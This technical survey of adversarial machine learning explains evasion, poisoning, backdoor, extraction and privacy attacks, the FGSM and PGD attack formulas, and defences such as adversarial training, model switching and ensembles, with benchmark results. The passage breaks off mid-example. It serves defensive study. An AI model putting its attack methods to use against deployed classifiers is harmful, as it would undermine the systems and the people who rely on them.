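# Adversarial training, model switching and generalised models as defences for machine-learning systems

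## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the three defences

A machine-learning system learns from examples. Engineers collect training data, such as photographs with correct labels, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The finished model then processes new inputs. This approach relies on the new inputs coming from much the same source as the training data, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace such attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, the layered models behind image recognition and, today, language models. Adversarial machine learning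 is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

Three of those defences are adversarial training, model switching and generalised models. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks labelled with the correct answers. Model switching means keeping several models and changing which one the system uses. "Generalised model" can mean either several models whose outputs the system combines or one model with unusually broad training.

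### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model. The altered input is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would judge its meaning unchanged. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a public catalogue usually known as ATLAS, includes a 2019 case in which researchers at the security firm Skylight found one string of characters that could be appended to a malicious file to get it past Cylance's AI malware detector.

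Poisoning attacks happen while the model is still learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 a coordinated group of users sent it abusive messages until it produced similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. In a backdoor attack, a less noticeable form of poisoning, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The finished model then gives the attacker's label to any image that carries the patch.

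Model extraction means copying a model through its public interface. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent text to commercial translation services and used the replies to train a copy of nearly the same quality. The group then built adversarial examples against the copy, which caused wrong words, vulgar output and missing sentences when used on the live Google Translate and Systran services.

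Privacy attacks recover information about the training data. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker works out whether one person's record was in the training set. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this may be enough to reveal the person's diagnosis. A simple version of the attack uses models' tendency to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. Vassilev and colleagues also class model extraction as a privacy attack, because it leaks the model owner's confidential information.

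The three defences are mostly answers to evasion. Extraction still matters to them, because a stolen copy gives an attacker something to practise on.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a wrong answer the attacker wanted.

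A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or substitute models. The attacker can use repeated queries to estimate which changes help if the outputs include confidence scores, or to search along the boundary between two answers if they include only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also skip the queries and rely on transfer, which is when an attack built against one model also works on another.

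The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. It needs a measure of size. The commonest for images is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which looks only at the pixel that changed most. If δ is the list of changes, the rule is

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

When pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.031 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to about 8 of 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see. Another measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many.

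A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete robustness claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. They also object to threat models that cap the attacker's computing effort at, say, a few thousand steps, because a model is no more robust if an equally successful attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

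Attackers outside the laboratory don't have to keep their changes within ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that combines several models. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, which requires no calculus. High robust accuracy at a small ε is therefore evidence that a model can withstand small changes, but little evidence that it can withstand changes such as a cropped logo.

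### Computing an attack

The attacker's main tool is the gradient. A model's loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones.

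Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a method that takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, so it moves every pixel by the full perturbation budget in the direction that increases the loss.

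A linear model shows why such small changes can add up. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results into a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The budget is ε = 0.05. An attacker who wants a lower score moves each input by 0.05 against the sign of its weight. Every input then contributes a fall of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and all 1,000 contributions point the same way:

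$$1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 0.05. The contributions are the same size as before, but about half of them cancel the other half, and the typical net change is only

$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.016.$$

The attacker's chosen change lowers a score of +0.4 to −0.1, which flips the answer. The random change leaves the score close to 0.4, and would have to shift it by about 25 times the typical amount to have the same effect.

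With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the chosen change moves the score by εmn and the random one by about εm√n. The attacker's advantage is therefore √n, which grows with the size of the input and is nearly 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 inputs). This is also why training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, against 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

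For a linear model, the one-step method finds the strongest possible attack within the budget. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so this budget is smaller than it sounds, and people can still read the altered images. Neural networks did little better. On all ten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

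Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the space of inputs into regions, and the output follows a straight line inside each region and bends at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and that the output bent more in the attack's direction than in a random one. The example with 1,000 inputs is therefore exact for linear models but only a rough guide to networks, although FGSM works on both.

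The bends also give a reason to take more than one step, since a gradient measured at the start may point the wrong way a short distance later. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and measures the gradient afresh each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any input outside the budget back to its edge. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to the allowed range. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the third step lowers the pixel's value, a correction the one-step method cannot make. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the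 search needed to converge, and considered using an iterative method far more important than which one they used.

### The argument for each defence

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD against the model during training and feeds the results back with their correct labels, so that the weights come to fit the worst inputs the attack can find within the budget. The case for it goes like this:

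1. The attacks used in training come close to the worst that the budget allows.
2. The model can learn to answer those inputs correctly, and the skill carries over to inputs outside the training set.
3. Real attackers stay within the same budget, under the same measure of size.
4. So real attackers will seldom find an input that fools the model.

A weak training attack undermines all of this, because the model learns to resist that attack and nothing stronger.

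Model switching leaves the individual models as they are. The operator keeps several models for the same task and either draws one at random for each query or replaces the active one from time to time. Security engineers know the wider idea as moving target defence. The reasoning is:

1. An attacker has to build an adversarial example against some particular model.
2. The attacker cannot tell which model will answer when the example arrives.
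3. An example built against one of the models usually fails on the others.
4. So most attacks will miss, and the attacker will have to spend more queries on each success.

Secrecy and randomness establish the second premise but not the third, which is about transfer and depends on real differences between the models. An attacker with access to all the models may also get around the first premise by building one example against the whole set.

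A generalised model in the first sense combines several models. Each one processes every input, and the system averages their outputs or takes a vote. An attacker therefore faces all the models at once, rather than one at a time as with switching.

1. Models that differ in design or training make different mistakes on attacked inputs.
2. An input that fools one member therefore leaves most of the others right.
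3. The attacker cannot easily find a single change that fools a majority.
4. So the combined answer stays right more often than a single model's would.

In the second sense, a generalised model is a single broad model trained on wide-ranging data or many tasks. The hope that it will resist attacks draws on an explanation of adversarial examples that Vassilev and colleagues report, in which image models rely on patterns that predict the label but do not match what people see.

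1. Adversarial examples exploit habits that a model picked up from narrow training.
2. Broader training replaces those habits with features closer to the ones people use.
3. The improvement covers the inputs an attacker would search for, as well as the unfamiliar inputs that turn up by themselves.
4. So a broad model resists attack without special training.

The linear example gives reason to doubt that the improvement extends to the attacker's inputs. The model with 1,000 inputs handles random changes almost perfectly but fails completely under a chosen change of the same size, so good performance on unfamiliar inputs does not by itself imply robustness. An early result raises the same doubt about both senses. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that neither pretraining nor model averaging made networks much less vulnerable. Their networks were tiny by present standards, so the finding should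 carry limited weight for today's broad models.

### What official catalogues recommend

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, listed 37 protective measures in the July 2026 version of ATLAS. One is "Predictive AI Model Hardening", which includes adversarial training. Another is "Predictive AI Ensembles", "ensemble" being the usual technical term for a combined model. According to that entry, the models in an ensemble should differ in architecture, training, features or model family, and their answers should be combined so that an input that evades one model does not determine the outcome. No entry covers switching between models or treats broad training as a protection against adversarial examples.

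ATLAS entries are suggestions, and some have a poor record. For example, the hardening entry also names defensive distillation, in which a second model trains on the softened outputs of a first, but Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack by Carlini and Wagner works against it.

For evasion attacks, the NIST taxonomy lists only three classes of defence as having "proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which for some inputs yields a mathematical guarantee against ℓ2 changes up to a certain size. Formal verification uses logical methods to prove that no change within the budget can alter the answer, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks. All three have drawbacks, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy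 on clean inputs. The taxonomy includes combined models as a defence against poisoning. The defender trains several models and has them vote, in some versions giving each a separate share of the data so that a few bad examples reach only a few models.

Adversarial training is the only one of the three defences that both bodies recommend against evasion, and neither body presents the three as a set.

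### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Much of NIST's caution comes from a series of defences that looked strong until someone tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker studies the finished defence and can then do anything the threat model permits. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working attack to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

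"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradient masking, which makes a model appear robust by misleading the attack's search, although adversarial examples still exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within each defence's own threat model.

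One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient vanishes. The attackers ran the defence unaltered to get its output, and substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding only when they computed the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the 50% the designers had reported to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%. This is worse than adversarial training alone, apparently because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training.

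Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers tested an attack over a handful of fixed random patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and thought an attack over many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step of their attack and used the average to alter the image. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Against a different randomised defence, ten draws per step were enough. In principle, an attacker could also average over a random choice of models, so model switching may be vulnerable to the same method.

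An evaluator can look for several signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one, although the weaker attack should do worse in each case. Random guessing within the budget may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. A larger budget may not help the attacker, or an unlimited one may give less than 100% success, even though the attacker could then replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running many attacks and counting an input as safe only if all of them fail.

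Defences continued to fail despite better advice. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and co-workers later broke 13 more with adaptive attacks. Of the nine defences in the 2018 study, the two that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. The weaker one kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.015. The other, the PGD-based method of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% at ε = 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

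## How adversarial training hardens a model

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later versions start from it. Theirs is the PGD-based method that held up in the 2018 re-examination. The problem has a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

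In this formula, as before, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The attacker adds the change δ, and the condition under "max" limits the change to each pixel to the budget ε. The inner maximum is therefore the highest loss that any permitted attack can cause on that image. D is the source of the images, and 𝔼 is the average over that source, in practice over the training set. For the outer minimum, training looks for the weights that make this average worst-case loss as low as possible. Ordinary training solves the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

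If the inner maximum is low enough for some image, no change within the budget can fool the model on it, whichever attack produces the change. That would be much better than resisting only known attacks. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst input that an attack such as PGD can find.

### One training step

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, each step went as follows:

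1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Start from a random point within the budget around each image and run PGD, holding the weights still. The budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

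When an image comes up again, the weights have changed and the old attack is out of date, so the program computes a new one.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, because they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the shortcut anyway and saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training.

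They also checked whether PGD comes close to the worst case, which is the first premise of the argument for adversarial training. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The altered images it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that a gradient search seldom misses a much worse image, though it cannot rule out an isolated one that gradients do not lead to.

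The trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Attacks built on a separately trained copy were weaker and left its accuracy at 64.2%.

### Why the model learns something different

For a linear model the inner search has an exact answer, which makes the effect of training easy to see. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the model answer with the sign of w·x, where w is its list of weights. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the answer is right. As in the earlier linear example, the worst change moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so the lowest margin is

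$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\, w\cdot x \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Adversarial training of a linear model is ordinary training with ε times the sum of the absolute weights subtracted from every margin. Each unit of weight on a feature reduces every margin by ε, so a feature that adds less than ε to the margin per unit of weight, on average, is not worth using.

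Suppose each feature equals the label times some mean, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One strong feature has a mean of 1, and a thousand weak features have a mean of 0.03 each. Any one weak feature alone would give the right label only 51.2% of the time.

The most accurate ordinary model sets its weights in proportion to the means, so the strong feature gets 1 and each weak one 0.03. The average margin is 1 + 1,000 × 0.03² = 1.9, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of √1.9 ≈ 1.378. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Clean accuracy is then

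$$\Phi(1.9/1.378) = \Phi(1.378) \approx 91.6\%.$$

The absolute weights add up to 1 + 1,000 × 0.03 = 31, so an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.05 lowers the margin by 0.05 × 31 = 1.55, to an average of 0.35. Accuracy drops to Φ(0.35/1.378) ≈ 60.0%.

Nearly all of the damage comes through the weak features. The attack moves the mean of each one from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.02 on the wrong side, so together they subtract 0.6 from the margin instead of adding 0.9. The strong feature's mean falls only from 1 to 0.95.

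Adversarial training at this budget gives the weak features zero weight. The resulting model has an accuracy of Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% on clean inputs and Φ(0.95) ≈ 82.9% under attack. This is 7.5 points lower on clean inputs and 22.9 points higher on attacked ones than without adversarial training, so overall accuracy improves only if an attacker has altered more than about a quarter of the inputs.

The weak features carried real information about the label, but an attacker could reverse it with a small perturbation. The attack budget determines how much of this information the training discards. At ε = 0.02, each weak feature would still have a mean of 0.01 after the attack, and the best robust model would give it a smaller weight rather than drop it.

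### Why size matters

A network needs more capacity to classify images robustly than to classify clean images alone. An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the right side of a boundary, but a robust one has to put the whole box of permitted changes around the image on that side, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although networks of that size could learn the task well from clean images.

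Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found the same limit at the level of single images. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 networks of MobileNet-V2, a compact design, got the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong, compared with 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. The larger design can therefore learn most of the images that the smaller one cannot.

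The second premise also requires the skill to carry over to new images, but adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while on the training images it keeps rising. Lee and Chung attribute much of this to the unlearnable images, which the network memorises by their noise. The usual precaution is to keep the weights that did best on a held-out set.

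### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most figures since 2020 come from AutoAttack, a test by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 table uses the same budget as Mądry and colleagues, ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 under ℓ∞.

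The project's description page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry, lists three entry rules. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation while making a prediction. These rules exclude many defences that depend on gradient masking. They also exclude random model switching, so the leaderboard does not compare that defence with adversarial training.

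A model's AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on its robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled other sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under ℓ∞. They also found that model rankings depend heavily on ε, the maximum perturbation size. When they varied ε on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

### TRADES and generated data

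The basic objective trains only on attacked images, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one. Write p(x) for the probabilities that the model gives to each label. The TRADES loss is

$$J(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term penalises the model when an attack changes its output. If a model choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one, the first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the second term is 1.13, about nine-tenths of the total loss.

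Raising β should trade clean accuracy for robustness, but only up to a point. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried several values on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% but left AutoAttack accuracy at about 71.3%. At β = 6, both were lower, at 93.1% and 70.7%.

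Another remedy for robust overfitting is more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but an image generator trained on them can produce millions more. Several groups in the RobustBench table have used the same large network, WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, each 16 times the standard width), so their results give a rough idea of the benefit, although their training recipes also differed in other ways. The network reached 57.1% in 2020 without extra images, 66.1% in 2021 with 100 million generated ones, and 70.7% in 2023 with a better generator.

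Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the share of generated images. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased their transformer's accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%, and its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. Transformers need a lot of data, so the gain may be smaller for other designs. The result suggests that much of the apparent trade-off on small datasets comes from a shortage of images. In the linear example, though, the trade-off remains however much data there is.

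### The cost of training, and one-step shortcuts

Adversarial training adds nothing to the cost of using a model of a given size. All the extra work is in training, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted it in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running the model once. An ordinary training step takes about three: one to get the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. A step with TRADES and ten PGD steps takes about 27:

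- 20 for the attack, since each PGD step needs one forward pass and about as much work again for the gradient with respect to the image;
- 1 for the output on the clean image, which the attack needs for comparison;
- 6 for the loss on both images and the gradient for the weights.

That is nine times as many passes as ordinary training. Counted the same way, the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 passes, a little under six times as many as ordinary training, and training on a one-step attack takes 5, less than twice as many.

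One-step training saves computation but has a serious fault. At the perturbation size used for CIFAR-10, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples were robust to those examples but had no robustness against PGD. FGSM uses the gradient of the model being trained, so training can lower the loss by making that gradient misleading, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

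*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Florian Tramèr and co-workers, proposed a way round this. It generated some of the training attacks from other models that had already been trained, so their gradients didn't change as the new model learned. Despite its name, the method produces a single model, which makes predictions without the others. It was meant to protect against transferred attacks, and Mądry and colleagues pointed out that PGD with white-box access could still reliably fool such networks.

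Later researchers got one-step training to work by adding random starting points and extra penalties, although it can still fail without warning. Pan (2026) tracked one such failure in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In a single pass through the data, a network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, and saved copies of the weights showed that the fall took only about 75 batches. During those batches, the training loss gave no sign of a problem, clean accuracy rose, the one-step attack used in training kept failing, and even a three-step attack put robust accuracy at 86%.

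Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier steps, which had stayed robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimising the loss did little to reverse the collapse. Pan's remedy is to test the model on held-out images after each pass and reset the weights to their average if robustness has dropped sharply.

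The reset works only with a modified loss that ties the clean and attacked outputs together. In plain one-step training, the average eventually drifts as well. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the modified loss alone, but none did when the reset was added. With both, a small ResNet-18 network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the method slightly beat its multi-step reference with about half the computation.

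### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows leading results at ε = 8/255. The 2017 figure was measured with 20-step PGD and the others with AutoAttack, a harder test, so early progress was somewhat larger than it looks.

| Year | Network | Weights (millions) | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Widened ResNet (Mądry and colleagues) | – | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
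| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | about 37 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | about 365 | generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 transformer (Wu and colleagues) | about 300 | generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2024 network, at 73.71%, is the best entry in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the RobustBench table, which dates from about mid-2025. The leaderboard seems not to have changed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget in July 2026, and the newest were from 2024.

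Bunzel names a different leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies a network after training, in this case the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, and the copied table gives it 73.10%. Most likely, 75.28% is the AutoAttack score and 73.10% is the result of a stronger attack, since RobustBench aims to report the best known figure for each model. The table supports this explanation. It lists two MeanSparse entries alongside their unmodified versions, and both rank below those versions, as would be expected if the modification had mostly made AutoAttack's search harder.

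The transformer of Wu and colleagues scored 74.97%, higher than any model in the copied table, which does not include it. Its lead comes more from longer training than from the new design. After 2,000 passes through the data, a smaller transformer scored 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for WideResNet-70-16. The larger transformer scored 72.2% after 2,000 passes and reached 74.97% only after 10,000.

### How far scale can go

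Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power alone would close the remaining gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula of the kind used for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

L combines the loss on attacked test images with some loss on clean ones. N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

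The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for the computing power spent on it, and that with good data the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing power on more images, scored 71.6%, about one percentage point higher than the 267-million-weight network. The 73.71% record used more computing power and 500 million training images.

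The forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated data, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024, and is better read as an argument for improving them than as a prediction.

Some attacked images no longer match their labels, which may explain why the forecast ceiling is about 90% rather than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team labelled these images and chose the original label only about 64% of the time. If people would get all the other images right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90.5%, close to the forecast ceiling. The attack had blurred the object away in some images and produced a fairly clear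 picture of something else in others. Using GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 images as no longer matching their labels. Leaving these out raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The panel of three colleagues was small, and the 90.5% figure depends on an assumption about images they never labelled. But the finding does expose a weakness in adversarial training, which assumes that a change within ε leaves the correct label correct. When ε is 8 levels out of 255 and images are only 32 by 32 pixels, a strong attack on a robust network sometimes changes an image so much that its label becomes wrong. Preliminary results suggest that this also happens during training, in which case the model learns from wrong labels.

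### What the 2026 methods add

Much of the newer work varies the strength of the training attack from image to image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified images whose predicted class an attack could change with only a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but had little effect on robustness, while weakening the attack on the other images did serious damage. Their method therefore uses a smaller fixed budget for the easily changed images. It also penalises the model when its output on a blend of two attacked copies of an image differs from the blend of its outputs on the clean copies.

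Lee and Chung studied distillation, in which a small network learns from the output probabilities of a large robust one. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a worse student. According to their analysis, this happens when the teacher is confident about images that the student is too small to learn robustly, which leads the student to memorise noise. They recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about those images, even if another teacher scores higher on robustness.

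Other methods add to an existing recipe. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on robust error that depends on how correlated a network's weights are, and added a penalty on that correlation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a plug-in component that raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points. For that figure, an image counts as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, PGD at two lengths and one further attack, which together are a weaker test than AutoAttack. Much of this work uses small networks, and it is not yet known whether the gains would add to those from generated data and longer training.

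*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) changed the goal of training to raising the probability that a model withstands a random small change to an image. The method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples in each batch. This goal is sensible for sensor noise or wear on a road sign, but much weaker for security, because attackers do not pick their changes at random.

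## Where adversarial training fails

Adversarial training protects a model to the extent that the attacks used in training resemble those it later faces. Real attacks can differ in size, kind and the model the attacker used to develop them, and even an identical attack does more damage on images the model has not seen before. Adversarial training also has side effects on unattacked inputs.

### Changes of a different size

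In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained five versions of a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, each at a different budget. They attacked each version at all five budgets with 20 steps of PGD. The last row of the table shows results for a sixth network, which they designed to take the budget as an extra input.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
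|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| budget as an input | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Protection weakens gradually as attacks exceed the training budget. Training at a large budget also protects against attacks at smaller budgets. Compared with ordinary training, training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 points and raises it by 43 points on images attacked at that budget. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if attackers have altered more than about a fifth of the inputs, although a defender may care more about those inputs than about the rest.

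In the sixth network, a small added component turns the stated budget into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the main network's internal features. Training draws budgets at random, so the network learns a range of behaviours, and the stated budget selects one. The operator has to choose a setting without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the input, though Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a mismatched setting. The design did poorly with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where it scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget alone.

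### Changes of a different kind

Robustness to one kind of change can even rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for a simple task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The proof compares the ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes and so allows a big change to one feature.

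Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move that feature from +1 to only 0.94, which doesn't change the model's answer, but an ℓ1 budget of 2 is enough to move it to −1 and flip the answer.

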